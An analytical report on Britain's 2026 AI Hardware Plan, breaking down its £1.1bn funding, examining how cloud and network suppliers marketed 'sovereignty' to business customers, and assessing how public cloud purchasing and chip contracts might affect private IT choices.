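# Industry response to Britain's 2026 AI sovereignty plan and what it means for IT and cloud choices

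## What the June 2026 plan pays for

The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) is a policy paper on the chips and other semiconductor technology that artificial intelligence runs on. Ministers published it on 8 June 2026, during London Tech Week, and put its value at over £1.1bn. Most of the money is for a supercomputer for researchers, and the rest is for supporting British chip companies and training engineers. The trade press called it the "AI sovereignty plan", and by August companies that sell cloud, network and AI services were telling business customers what it meant for their choice of supplier. The plan's effect on those customers, if any, depends on its contents, which the headlines did not describe reliably.

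The government's case starts from the market for AI chips, which a few large companies dominate. Buyers are moving from general-purpose processors to chips built for particular tasks, and ministers see an opening for newcomers. Britain is strong in chip design (Arm, whose designs are in most smartphones, has its headquarters in Cambridge), but ministers complain that other countries too often turn British inventions into products. In *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, the day after publication, the then technology secretary gave a blunter reason: five companies control 70% of the world's AI compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI.

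### The sum

The plan has four pillars, and each has one main sum.

| Pillar | Main sum | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | £750m | A supercomputer for public research |
| Investment | Up to £150m | A British Business Bank stake in a venture fund |
| Innovation | £120m | Grants, prototyping and testing for chip companies |
| Skills | £80m | Bursaries, doctoral training and work in schools |
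| Total | £1,100m | |

The plan also includes £18m for research into hardware security, listed among the innovation measures separately from the £120m. It is unclear whether officials counted this £18m in the total. Their phrase "over £1.1 billion" fits £1,118m slightly better than £1,100m, but the plan has no table that settles the point, and the difference hardly matters at this level of rounding.

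The British Business Bank is state-owned, so all four main sums are public money. The plan nevertheless describes the £1.1bn as "public and private investment". Kendall called it government support, which fits the figures better. Private investors will presumably put money into the venture fund too, but that will be in addition to the £1.1bn.

Some larger figures in the same list cannot be part of the total. Adding the £500m Sovereign AI Fund, a state venture fund that ministers launched in April 2026, would alone bring the sum to £1.6bn. The National Cloud Infrastructure Programme, which is meant to coordinate how public bodies buy cloud services, totals several billion pounds.

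It is harder to tell how much of the £1.1bn was new in June. The UK government's press release, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, lists £45m of new support in the skills pillar, so the pillar's other £35m was not new. In its 2025 Compute Roadmap, the government had already promised to spend over £1bn on expanding the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the pool of public supercomputers that the new machine will join. Ministers called the £750m for the supercomputer new, but the department in charge described it as a continuation of that expansion. This suggests that at least some of the money comes out of the earlier promise, though the plan does not reconcile the two figures.

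### Where the smaller sums go

Developing a chip can take years and cost millions before a company knows whether the design works. The £120m funds early grants, joint research and help with prototypes during that period. At least £20m of it expands the Scaling Inference Lab near Cambridge, where companies can run new hardware on real AI workloads and show customers the results. Inference means running a trained model. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder of high-risk research, had already put £50m into the same area.

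The £80m for skills splits into £48m for an existing semiconductor programme, £12m for a doctoral training centre in chip design and £20m to top up the funding of 500 PhD students. The government expects the industry to be 10,400 workers short by 2030 if it grows by 7% a year. The most visible remedy is undergraduate bursaries, which rise from 300 in the 2025–26 academic year to 500 in 2027–28, a useful increase but a small one compared with the shortage.

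Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm whose partners include the former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, will lead the venture fund and open its first office outside the United States. The bank plans to invest up to £150m, its largest commitment to any fund, but in June the investment still depended on due diligence and legal negotiations.

### Chips inside the supercomputer

Press coverage of the plan tends to list £750m, £400m, £250m and £150m one after another, as if they were separate pots. They are not. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology looked for somewhere to put the machine, has the clearest breakdown of the £750m:

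- £150m for new inference chips, through an Advance Market Commitment
- £250m for a later purchase of more specialised hardware
- £350m for hardware from established vendors, the data centre and its infrastructure

The widely reported £400m of chip purchases is the sum of the first two lines and is already included in the £750m. The third line deserves more notice than it got, because it means some of the money in a sovereignty plan will go to established suppliers for the general-purpose core of the machine. DSIT also left room for extra spending on running costs and a possible quantum module.

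An Advance Market Commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that is not yet on the market, provided it meets a technical specification agreed beforehand. It gives a chip start-up a customer it can point to when talking to investors, before its product is finished. The government raised this commitment from £100m to £150m and said it would award the contracts in the summer, but did not announce them until 6 December, in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). The contracts are worth £146.8m and went to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai.

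All three are British. Sandle, Tabahriti and Young (2026) had reported for Reuters in June that the chips would come from British firms, in *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding*. The plan itself was less definite and described an opportunity for AI hardware companies, including British ones.

The bank's £150m is separate from the market commitment, under which the state buys chips. The bank is investing the £150m in the venture fund in return for a share of whatever the fund earns. The two are easier to confuse because the bank also invested in Fractile in November, a few weeks before Fractile won its chip contract.

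### Where the machine will stand

*UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, Blackman's report for the trade site RCR Wireless, placed the plan's supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. This was wrong when the report appeared, because DSIT was still inviting research organisations to offer a site in late July, with a deadline of 10 August.

The mistake is easy to understand because Edinburgh is also getting a £750m supercomputer. EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, announced it a year before the plan in *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer* (2025). Building work had begun by late June 2026, according to EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026). The Edinburgh machine will do high-precision modelling and simulation, for example of the climate, whereas the plan's machine is for AI. The UK government mentioned the Edinburgh project in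 its press release on the plan, but as "in addition to" the £1.1bn.

The notice does not bar Edinburgh from offering to host the AI machine as well, so Blackman could still turn out to be right. The Cabinet Office's six-month progress report, *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), published on 8 December, did not name a host. The first phase is due to go live in early 2028 and the full service in the 2029–30 financial year.

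### One plan, several names

Keir Starmer (2026), then prime minister, announced a strategy to develop "sovereign compute capability" in *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, the day the plan came out. Trade publications took up the phrase "sovereign compute", including Computer Weekly in *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) and, two days later, Capacity in *UK government commits £400m to AI chip purchases in sovereign compute push* (2026).

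The "strategy" in Starmer's speech looks like another name for part of the hardware plan. He listed about £400m of specialist chips, a bigger testbed for AI computing systems and support from a multi-billion-pound infrastructure programme, all of which are in the plan. Adding the two budgets together would therefore count the same money twice. Sandle and colleagues wrote that the plan "builds on" the £400m, but the $1.5bn in their headline is the £1.1bn converted to dollars, not a total that includes the £400m.

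Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) recorded, and two days later the new government announced that it was breaking up DSIT, the department behind the plan. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, while a renamed business department took on science and innovation. The new government kept the plan. The business department announced the chip contracts, and by December the Cabinet Office counted more than £300m as "delivered". That word overstates the progress, because the total includes contracts for chips that will go into a machine nobody can use until 2028.

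### What changes for a firm that buys cloud services

A British firm might keep its customer records with a US cloud company, in that company's London data centre. The US company is probably a hyperscaler, meaning a very large cloud provider, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google. If the firm's directors read about an AI sovereignty plan and ask whether their own arrangements are "sovereign", they could mean several things, and it helps to distinguish them.

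**Data residency** is the country where data is physically stored and processed. For this firm that is Britain, as long as the backups stay here too.

**Data sovereignty** concerns which countries' laws apply to data, and which authorities can obtain it, wherever it is stored. British law applies to records stored in London, but American law may also apply if the company holding them is American.

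**Operational control** covers who runs and supports the service, who can shut it off, and from where. If the US company's engineers can administer the London systems from Seattle, much of the control is in Seattle, even if no records leave London.

**Vendor lock-in** occurs when switching providers would be so expensive, slow or risky that the firm stays, however good or bad the service is. Suppose the firm has built its billing software around the US company's own database. To move, it would have to rewrite and test the software, and risk an outage in the meantime.

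A supplier can truthfully promise British data residency without changing the other three, so "sovereign" in a sales brochure may mean only that the data stays in Britain.

The plan changes none of the four for this firm. It places no duty on private companies, so they do not have to keep data in Britain, buy British chips or review their suppliers. It also offers them no commercial cloud service. The nearest thing is AIRR, which the UK government describes as a resource for researchers and start-ups. DSIT says small and medium-sized firms and public bodies can also use it free of charge, and plans to add an "AIRR Cloud". A small company with an AI project can get time on it, as Astronomical AI did to develop tools for lung cancer diagnosis. But officials allocate that time under the programme's own access policy, and AIRR is not suitable for running a customer database.

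Use of the existing machines supports this. Salmon (2026) reported in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that universities were the heaviest users in AIRR's first phase, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. He also described a study by the consultancy Technopolis, which estimated that national programmes meet around 15% of British demand for advanced compute. Industry relied largely on commercial clouds, even though the survey sample probably leaned towards existing users of the national machines.

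Ministers use "sovereignty" to mean a British share in designing the chips that the rest of the world needs, and the bargaining power that comes with it. "We will not seek to replicate every part of global supply chains," Kendall wrote in her foreword, and she said Britain would keep working with established global providers. The government hopes to win the hyperscalers as customers, among others, and one stated purpose of the expanded Scaling Inference Lab is to show them new British hardware. If that goes well, British-designed chips could end up in the US company's London data centre, but the firm's records would still be there under the same contract.

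## What suppliers told business customers in August 2026

The hardware plan places no requirements on firms that buy cloud services. Yet about ten weeks after its publication, Gavin Jones of BT Wholesale told technology resellers that it had put control of infrastructure "firmly on the boardroom agenda". His contributed article for ITPro, *Sovereignty is the channel's next trust test*, was online by 17 August. The cybersecurity site SC Media UK repeated his claims as news on 19 August. On 25 August, a policy executive at Cloudflare, an American internet company, described sovereignty quite differently.

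The worry behind these articles is real, but Jones and the Cloudflare executive each defined sovereignty in a way that suits what their employer sells. Neither identified a part of the plan that affects an ordinary company's IT.

### BT's advice to resellers

BT Wholesale is the part of BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, that sells network services to other companies. Many of those companies are resellers and service firms that sell the services on to business customers. The trade calls them "the channel". Jones is BT Wholesale's director of wholesale partners, so his readers were people he hopes will sell BT's products.

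He began with the plan's supercomputer and its money for British chips, which he read as a message about how much control Britain has over the computing, networks and suppliers its economy relies on. He added that serious cyberattacks had made business buyers ask about control as well as price and performance. He therefore advised resellers to raise security early in sales conversations, keep customers informed after the sale, and be able to show control of data, operations and technology.

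Jones wants resellers to tell customers where data is stored and handled, and whether UK law applies to it. On operations, he wants them to explain who runs the service, because a British provider may rely on third parties or on support teams abroad. He uses "technical control" to refer to what happens when circumstances change. A manufacturer with connected production systems needs to know that the service can recover from a failure, and that the company will not be stuck with an arrangement that no longer suits it.

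These are good questions even for a customer who has never heard of the plan. Suppose a small firm buys its phone lines, backups and out-of-hours support from one reseller. The reseller may get the lines from BT, the backups from an American cloud company and the support from a contractor in a third country. Even if the reseller truthfully promises that the firm's data stays in Britain, the firm may not know who can access the backups.

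Jones's answer is less useful than his questions. He recommended vendors that can "100% confirm sovereignty of infrastructure" across connectivity, cloud, voice and AI, the same four products BT had bundled into what it called the UK's first full suite of sovereign services. Advanced Television (2026) reported the launch on 23 April, more than six weeks before ministers published the plan.

BT's own suite might not score 100%. BT hosts its Sovereign Cloud in Britain and runs it with UK-based, security-cleared staff, but the data centre infrastructure comes from Rackspace Technology, a Texas company. For its sovereign AI service, BT is working with Nscale, a British data centre firm, and Nvidia, the American chip maker. Yet BT Wholesale's *Why cyber security wins or loses the deal*, a chapter of a research report for resellers, says sovereignty includes keeping critical systems independent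 of foreign providers who could "compromise or disable them". BT could reasonably reply that an American chip in a British building is hard to switch off from abroad, and that its own staff control access to the rest. That reply would be about how much foreign involvement is acceptable, which customers need to discuss with suppliers, and a figure of "100%" cuts that discussion short.

BT accepts some foreign involvement in its own defences. In June it became the first UK company to join Project Glasswing, through which the American developer Anthropic gives it access to the Claude Mythos Preview model, according to Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. Relying on an American supplier because its product is good may well be the right decision for a company that has to protect a national network.

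For the April launch, BT had also commissioned a report from Assembly Research, a telecoms policy consultancy, which estimated the productivity benefits of digital sovereignty at £18bn. Assembly reasoned that worries about data security hold firms back from AI, that more control would give them the confidence to adopt it, and that adoption would raise productivity. It based the estimate on government projections and a review of other literature. The £18bn is therefore a projection that depends on every step holding, and it does not rely on demonstrated gains at firms that have bought sovereign services.

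### Four percentages and no sample size

Jones supported his argument with four figures, which he attributed only to "our research".

| Figure | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | IT decision-makers | UK data sovereignty is vital when choosing technology partners |
| 70% | IT decision-makers | Cyber risk is one of their organisation's top threats |
| 77% | Resellers | Customers would switch provider for better protection |
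| 89% | IT decision-makers | Providers should give proactive updates on how they protect their networks |

Only the 88% figure is about sovereignty. The others are about security, and a customer can want regular security updates from Microsoft as much as from BT. The 77% is the share of resellers who believe customers would switch suppliers. It doesn't measure how many customers have decided to do so.

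Even the 88% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much respondents would pay for sovereignty. An IT manager who calls UK data sovereignty vital may still choose an American company with a London data centre because that seems sovereign enough or because the alternative costs more.

Jones's article, the May press write-up of the research and the introduction to BT Wholesale's report, *Your key to a future unlocked*, don't give a sample size or method, though BT Wholesale may have published them elsewhere. The company was more open about an earlier survey. *Huge opportunity for tech buyers* reports that the research firm Coleman Parkes questioned 250 people in February 2024, including 75 IT decision-makers and 50 resellers. With 50 resellers, a result of 77% could be out by about 12 percentage points in either direction through chance alone. The 2026 sample was probably larger or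 smaller than 50, since no whole number of people out of 50 rounds to 77%.

More importantly, the survey probably predates the plan, which ministers published on 8 June, so it can't show that the plan changed buyers' minds. Computer Weekly's *BT Wholesale*, which reports the survey, was online by 14 May. It has the same 89% for proactive updates, the same warning that customers might switch for better security, and the same finding that buyers want proof of UK data sovereignty. It does not give the other three percentages, so Jones could have taken them from a later survey, but the overlap makes that unlikely.

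They had other reasons to worry, including the cyberattacks Jones mentioned. *The UK is getting the search for sovereignty wrong* (2026), an opinion article published by UKTN on 13 July, describes sovereignty as already a growing concern in boardrooms because of geopolitics, trade tensions and security. A year before the plan, the British cloud company Civo surveyed 1,006 UK IT leaders and found a wide gap between the control many organisations wanted over their data and what providers offered, SecurityBrief UK reported. Civo also sells cloud services, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

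The plan may still have had an effect. Some directors probably read about it and asked their IT managers a difficult question. To detect such an effect, a researcher would have to ask similar buyers the same questions before and after 8 June, or at least ask buyers what had made them reconsider, and Jones cited no evidence of either kind.

### How an opinion became news

Damore, in *UK government's AI sovereignty plan impacts IT infrastructure decisions*, condensed Jones's article into four paragraphs for SC Media UK and made its claim about boardrooms stronger. Damore wrote that the plan was "significantly influencing boardroom discussions" and that the country's focus on AI sovereignty was "prompting businesses to re-evaluate their technology partnerships". The second claim shares a sentence with the 88% figure, as if that figure measured the re-evaluation. In the next sentence, Damore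 gave a different explanation, attributing the heightened awareness to major cyber incidents.

Damore credited ITPro for the figures, which came from BT Wholesale, and named neither Jones nor BT. A reader would reasonably assume that a trade publication had carried out the survey. BT Wholesale uses its research to help resellers sell its services. In the report's security chapter, it advises them to make security central to their pitch and promises that they can "turn reassurance into revenue".

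A month later the same site, SC Media UK, published a longer article, *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. Its link for the plan leads to Damore's brief. The introduction says "experts" see the plan as a shift from abstract policy to practical questions of national control. The wording is almost exactly Damore's, and Damore was paraphrasing Jones, so the view appears to come from a single director at BT.

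### Cloudflare and the freedom to choose

Christiaan Smit heads public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at Cloudflare, whose worldwide network of data centres speeds up websites and protects them from attack. Customers can also run their own software and AI models on the network. TechRadar published Smit's article, *Keeping your options open*, in a section for outside contributors.

Smit's headline is about UK AI sovereignty, but his article starts from the European Union's Tech Sovereignty package, which includes a Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act. The trade body techUK, in Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package*, described the package as a turn from regulating technology towards building European capacity. Smit discussed it with British readers because he expects European policy to keep affecting the way many British organisations build and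 use AI. He also quoted UK government warnings about the need for more "control and leverage over frontier AI", meaning the most capable models. The article does not name the UK plan, so it is poor evidence of how industry responded to the £1.1bn, even though it came out in the same fortnight as Jones's.

Smit saw dependence on any single provider as the danger. He argued that a country can avoid it without building every layer of its own technology, as long as its organisations can choose and change suppliers. He recommended open standards, which let different companies' products work together, and access to several AI models, both open-source and proprietary. He also favoured networks that run AI close to its users, and pricing by use, so that a small organisation can experiment without a large upfront cost. He thought the location of stored data mattered less than whether an organisation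 could manage access, security and compliance.

This definition has a lot of merit, because a firm that could move to another supplier next month is better placed than one that could not, wherever the suppliers come from. But the list also closely describes Cloudflare's business, and the definition has a large gap. A British firm could spread its work across three American clouds and four American models, all using open standards, and count as sovereign in Smit's sense while still being exposed to American law and politics.

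Smit cited recent restrictions on access to Anthropic's most advanced models in some markets outside the United States as proof that choice is a strategic asset. Whether choice helps depends on who imposes the restriction. A customer can switch to a competitor if one company withdraws its model, but a government order may cover the competitor too. The customer would then need something beyond that government's reach, such as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters it can download and run on its own machines. Smit recommended open models alongside proprietary ones, so his advice can handle both cases. A firm that used only American commercial services would be protected only when a single company withdrew its model.

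The same TechRadar contributors' section had published *Why sovereign data is the future of UK AI* by 8 July. It is by the managing director of the UK arm of Zoho, an Indian company whose business software competes with Microsoft's and Google's. This article does not name the plan either. The Zoho executive wanted sensitive data to stay in Britain or in trusted jurisdictions, and saw sovereignty as a reason to look beyond the hyperscalers. The more practical advice was to give AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) only the data they need for a task. A firm can do this with any supplier, and it stops an agent from leaking files it doesn't need, such as payroll records.

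The Zoho article contains little evidence of change. The executive says organisations are "beginning to adopt" a wider mix of providers but gives no figures, and according to the opening paragraphs, the hyperscalers' UK business is still growing strongly.

### Control and capability

The people SC Media UK interviewed in September said more about the plan itself. Neil Thacker, privacy and data protection officer at the American cloud security company Netskope, saw the goal as building enough capability at home to reduce dependence without cutting Britain off from international suppliers. He thought the investment could give businesses more choice over where they run AI. That would be a real benefit, but a distant one, because it depends on British chip companies getting their products into commercial data centres.

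Gary Watson, chief executive of Stellanor Datacentres, talked more about countries than companies. He said countries that secure the computing power, infrastructure and skills for AI will have an economic and strategic advantage. That is plausible, though his company has a commercial interest in the claim.

Alwin Magimay, global head of AI at PA Consulting, said a business can achieve a good deal of sovereignty through domestic hosting, open-weight or smaller specialist models, and systems that can move between model providers. But if the most capable models belong to companies in another jurisdiction, he said, the business has "operational sovereignty" without "strategic sovereignty". He compared the risk to dependence on foreign energy.

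A retailer could run an open-weight model for customer service on a server in Manchester, and the model would keep working even if a foreign supplier changed its policy. But the retailer cannot change where the best models are built. The hardware plan does little about that either, since none of its main funding is for a British rival to the leading models.

Tristan Shortland, chief technology officer of the IT services firm Infinity Group, objected that "sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability". A company can move a system to Britain, put British staff in charge and end up with a worse one. Infinity Group does much of its work with Microsoft products, so this objection suits its business, just as a sovereign network suits BT's. It is still a fair criticism of Jones's advice, because his three kinds of control help a customer find out who runs a service and whether it will survive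 a failure, but not whether it works well.

Against the plan, the objection has less force, because most of the money is for capability of some kind.

Public bodies face the same choice between control and performance, often with more at stake. Giacomelli (2026), in *After DSIT, Britain's next AI test is sovereignty*, called for Britain to control the AI behind its public services.

### In June, a plan for chip makers

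ITPro had reported the first reactions in *UK's AI Hardware Plan welcomed by industry*. Andy McLean of the UK Semiconductor Centre was pleased to see public money joining the private investment already going into British chip companies. Steve Brierley, who runs the quantum computing company Riverlane, welcomed the support for skills and argued that the government could help as a "smart buyer" of new technology. He also wanted ministers to plan for AI, quantum and conventional high-performance computing together.

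McLean and Brierley were talking about industrial policy, and neither suggested that an ordinary business should review its cloud contracts. The difference from August probably reflects who was speaking. A semiconductor centre and a quantum company have an obvious interest in public investment in hardware, whereas BT Wholesale needs resellers to find customers. The plan's name also changed, from the "AI Hardware Plan" in ITPro's June headline to the "AI sovereignty plan" by the time Jones wrote for the site.

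Large foreign suppliers also used London Tech Week to announce investments. The American chip company AMD committed up to £2bn over five years, and Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, committed about £1.7bn to expand its UK capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027. Those two pledges alone could be worth more than three times as much as the plan. *UK Sovereign AI*, a review of the week by the University of Bristol's supercomputing centre, says the corporate pledges "may be the bigger signal".

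Nvidia was promoting several British deals as evidence of its commitment to the country, according to ITPro's *Nvidia touts its contribution to UK sovereign AI plans*. BT and Nscale, for example, are building "sovereign" data centres at three BT sites with Nvidia's technology. Nvidia, an American company that supplies much of the hardware, has so far gained business from Britain's wish for more control over AI.

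Suppliers can use the word "sovereign" this broadly because nobody enforces a definition. Capacity reported that Argyll Data Development, a Scottish firm, launched what it called the UK's first sovereign AI inference cloud on the day of Starmer's announcement, using hardware from SambaNova, a Silicon Valley chip designer. BT had already claimed a first of its own in April. *UK sovereign cloud push requires hybrid balance*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a sovereign cloud as one operated, located and governed entirely within a country's borders, but says that "sovereign" has no universally accepted definition.

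### One supplier or several

Hardly anyone in this discussion wants Britain to supply all its own technology. Smit called that neither practical nor necessary, and the UKTN article warned against treating the debate as a choice between full independence and full dependence. Chatham House, a foreign-policy think tank that does not sell cloud services, recommended cooperation with other countries over "hopeless attempts at autarky" in its July paper, *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026).

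The sharpest disagreement is over how many suppliers a customer should have. BT advertises connectivity, voice, cloud and AI "all delivered in one place", and Jones considered a vendor that covers all four a strong foundation for resellers. Smit would see a customer who bought all four from BT as dangerously dependent on one company. Under BT's offer, a single British company is responsible for everything, which may appeal to a firm with two IT staff, but leaving BT would mean replacing everything at once. Smit's approach gives the customer more bargaining power, but someone has to manage the extra contracts and check what each supplier depends on. A bank can do that more easily than a small manufacturer.

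They also disagree about how much the location of data matters. Jones's first question is about location, and the Zoho executive wanted sensitive data kept in Britain or somewhere trusted, while Smit considered location less important than good access controls. Such controls can keep out a criminal or a careless employee wherever the servers are, but they don't determine which country's courts can order the provider to hand over the data.

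Customers are almost absent from the August articles. IT decision-makers appear only as percentages, and no named buyer describes changing a contract because of the plan. The hyperscalers, the suppliers many customers would be leaving, also seem to have stayed out of the August discussion. The House of Lords Library cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had almost two-thirds of the world cloud market in 2025. Specialist British cloud companies do not appear to have joined in that month either, although Civo had already made their case in a 2026 report on the reach of American law.

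The public sector is also missing, which is strange in a debate about sovereign services. Pinsent Masons noted that governments are expected to be the main buyers of sovereign cloud, followed by regulated industries such as finance and by operators of critical infrastructure. Jones and Smit addressed businesses in general, most of which belong to none of these groups.

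## How government purchasing could change the cloud market

The August articles hardly mentioned public bodies, although they spend around £1bn a year on cloud services and could indirectly change what private companies can buy. If a government contract persuades a supplier to build a data centre near Leeds or finish a new chip, the supplier will look for other customers, which can include private firms.

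Three government purchasing programmes could change the cloud market: a scheme to pool public cloud purchases, the AI Research Resource, and the contracts for British chips. None is likely to give most companies a new option before 2028. The private capacity that Nebius announced in the same week as the hardware plan may arrive sooner, though it is sovereign only in a loose sense.

### Pooling a billion pounds a year

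Government departments mostly buy cloud services separately. They share a catalogue, G-Cloud, whose fifteenth version was due to open in August, according to Telecompaper's *UK launches G-Cloud 15 public sector cloud procurement framework*. The catalogue provides only a list of suppliers and standard terms, so each department still buys as one customer among many.

The National Cloud Infrastructure Programme would have government departments buy cloud services together. Woollacott (2026), in *Government launches new cloud buying program*, reported its launch on 2 December. Ministers want departments to have more choice and depend less on any one supplier. They also want British technology companies to get more chances to prove their products at scale.

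In May the top civil servants at the Cabinet Office and DSIT told MPs that the programme could underpin contracts worth £10bn to £40bn over ten years, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026). Spending of £1bn a year would total £10bn over that period. If spending started at £1bn and grew by 30% a year, the government's figure for growth in the whole UK cloud market, the total would be about £43bn. So the range seems to run from no growth to growth at roughly the market's pace. Both ends assume that nearly every public body takes part.

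Even if it bought as a single customer, the state would be a minority of the UK cloud market. The Government Digital Service's *Introducing the Cloud Challenge Book 2026* (2026) put that market at more than £10.5bn in 2024, over ten times the state's £1bn, and the market has presumably grown since.

### What officials want from suppliers

DSIT's *Cloud Challenge Book 2026*, published on 7 July 2026, is the best guide to what the programme might buy. It describes five problems and invites companies to propose solutions, but it is not a tender. Officials expect to pursue some of the solutions through the pooled programme. They want to replace outdated systems, which still make up 28% of the government's estate after 13 years of moving services to the cloud. They also want more infrastructure for AI, stronger security, more trained staff, and a way for the public sector to buy as one customer.

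The requirements on infrastructure and security could matter most to private firms. A cloud "region" is a group of data centres that a provider runs as one location, and providers often launch new services in some regions long before others. DSIT wants customers who must stay under British jurisdiction to have at least two fully featured regions to choose from, so they can survive the loss of one. It wants British regions to match the most advanced in the world on price and capability. It would also consider making public bodies put new systems in regions outside the south-east.

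DSIT also wants cloud environments that keep working, with little loss of function, when global connections are limited. The big cloud providers depend on management systems shared across countries, so a fault abroad can stop a service in Britain. If a hyperscaler built a more independent service for the government, it could also sell it to a bank, which would gain some independence without changing supplier.

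Companies that sell to government were pleased. Sopra Steria's *The Cloud Challenge Book* welcomed the document as "a significant moment for public sector transformation". Its support is unsurprising, since Sopra Steria is an IT services firm that could win some of the work.

### Newcomers or incumbents

Pooled public demand could help smaller suppliers expand. A British cloud company with two data centres may struggle to borrow for a third because it cannot show a bank who the customers will be. DSIT wants public bodies to forecast their demand together so that suppliers can "invest with confidence". A five-year forecast backed by a contract would help the company raise the money, and once the site was open, the company could sell spare capacity to a local insurer.

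The same forecast may be worth even more to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They can offer a discount on the whole government's spending, and few smaller companies could match them on price while also running two full regions and providing staff who can handle classified material. DSIT also wants departments to adopt centrally agreed services "by default". That would save a lot of paperwork but steer every department towards whichever companies won the central deal.

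Recent contracts suggest that incumbent cloud providers have a large advantage. In March, HMRC, the tax authority, gave Amazon Web Services (AWS) a £473m contract to move its systems out of old data centres and then host them. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the tender was restricted to hyperscalers and that only one cloud provider applied. AWS will also advise HMRC on keeping costs down, an apparent conflict of interest because HMRC pays AWS for the service. In its tender notice, HMRC (2025) blamed ageing hardware and software for its growing technical problems, and said its experience of cloud services so far had been encouraging.

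Kelly (2026) reported in *AWS cloud contract could cost Home Office over £1 billion* that a notice of planned purchases pointed to a large increase on the Home Office's 2023 contract with AWS. The new contract alone could equal a year of cloud spending by the whole public sector, though the Home Office would presumably spread the cost over several years. Nearly every UK public body depends on American hyperscalers, according to Stan (2026) in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk*. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that ministers seemed "worryingly comfortable" with such dependence.

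DSIT ruled out approaches that create "structural lock in or barriers to entry" for British suppliers and small firms, but it did not explain how officials would enforce this. Newcomers have a chance if the programme splits its purchases into smaller contracts or caps the share that one company can win, but little chance if it negotiates one national discount with each hyperscaler. Ministers planned to consult industry later in December, so the design was still open, but the incumbents will probably win most of the first stage because so many public services already run on their systems.

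### Why most companies cannot use the AI Research Resource

A large retailer cannot apply for computing time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which is open only to researchers, public bodies and smaller firms. It cannot buy time either, because AIRR does not sell it.

Spare capacity on AIRR is also shrinking. Salmon summarised an official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which found that capacity met demand during the first phase, but that demand was starting to reach the system's limits as the government's Sovereign AI fund gave start-ups time on it. The government wants AIRR to be 20 times its 2025 size by 2030, but many more applicants will be waiting for the new machines.

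Larger companies are more likely to benefit indirectly. Around two-fifths of users told the evaluators that AIRR had led to innovations, products or services. These users have some reason to praise free computing, but if even a quarter of them are right, some of those products will be sold to ordinary businesses.

### A £250m cloud tender with no announced winner

The government also intends to rent commercial cloud capacity for AIRR's users. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026), a February notice to potential suppliers, valued the contract at up to £250m including VAT, or about £214m without it. DSIT wanted one company to act as a broker that would subcontract to several cloud providers, connect their services to the AIRR website, and help users with support and forecasting. The broker could also use its own cloud.

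The £250m cloud tender is separate from both the £250m budget for AIRR's first phase and the £250m that the June plan sets aside for a later purchase of specialised hardware. DSIT was working on the tender months before the plan existed.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a winner. DSIT had expected to choose one by 16 March. By February it was still asking suppliers whether the broker model was feasible, and had moved the start of the contract to 23 June. At some point it extended a contract with Red Oak Consulting, worth £498,300, for advice that included "refinement of cloud procurement activity", according to Stotles' *AIRR Programme Lead and Design Support*. The department seems to have been rethinking the purchase, but it may have picked a supplier without announcing it.

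The tender became less useful to newcomers when DSIT restricted who could bid. DSIT originally planned a competitive flexible procedure, under which any interested supplier can usually ask to take part. By February, it had limited the competition to companies in Lot 6 of an existing government agreement, which Find a Tender, the official procurement site, lists as "Major Technology Services Transformation Programmes". A small British cloud company outside that group can now get the work only as a subcontractor.

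Whoever wins will spend much of the money with commercial clouds. That money could give a young British provider steady income, or it could go to the hyperscalers. In the short run, the spending might make things slightly worse for private buyers, since the government would be competing with them for the same chips.

### From a chip contract to a price list

The chip contracts could reach a private buyer in five steps:

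1. A British company delivers hardware that meets the agreed specification.
2. Engineers install it in the new AIRR supercomputer.
3. Researchers run real AI work on it, and the results show whether it is cheaper or faster than existing chips.
4. A cloud provider or data centre operator buys some.
5. Its customers pay less to run AI models, or get answers faster.

The government has not yet reached the first step. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai won their contracts in December, months later than planned. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects more than 450 jobs to follow. Companies in the group are trying to cut AI systems' power use, some by computing with light. Lumai will supply a server called Iris.

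*UK backs three AI chip firms with major contracts* (Daws, 2026) reports that ministers call this kind of early purchase a first. Few of the terms are public. According to *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (EconoTimes, 2026), officials did not publish each company's share or a delivery timetable, or explain why the £146.8m total was £3.2m below the budget. The only firm date is early 2028, when the first phase of the supercomputer should start with the new chips inside.

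Step four is the hardest because a cloud company that adopts a new chip has to adapt its software, train its engineers and trust a start-up to keep supplying parts. A working system in a public supercomputer would reassure the company on some of this, but researchers tolerate faults that commercial customers would not. To help, the government is giving Durham University £9.8m for the AIRR Foundry, a smaller supercomputer on which British companies can show their hardware to customers and investors. The Scaling Inference Lab near Cambridge does similar work and is already running British hardware. The Cabinet Office has raised the budget for the lab's expansion from £20m to £25m.

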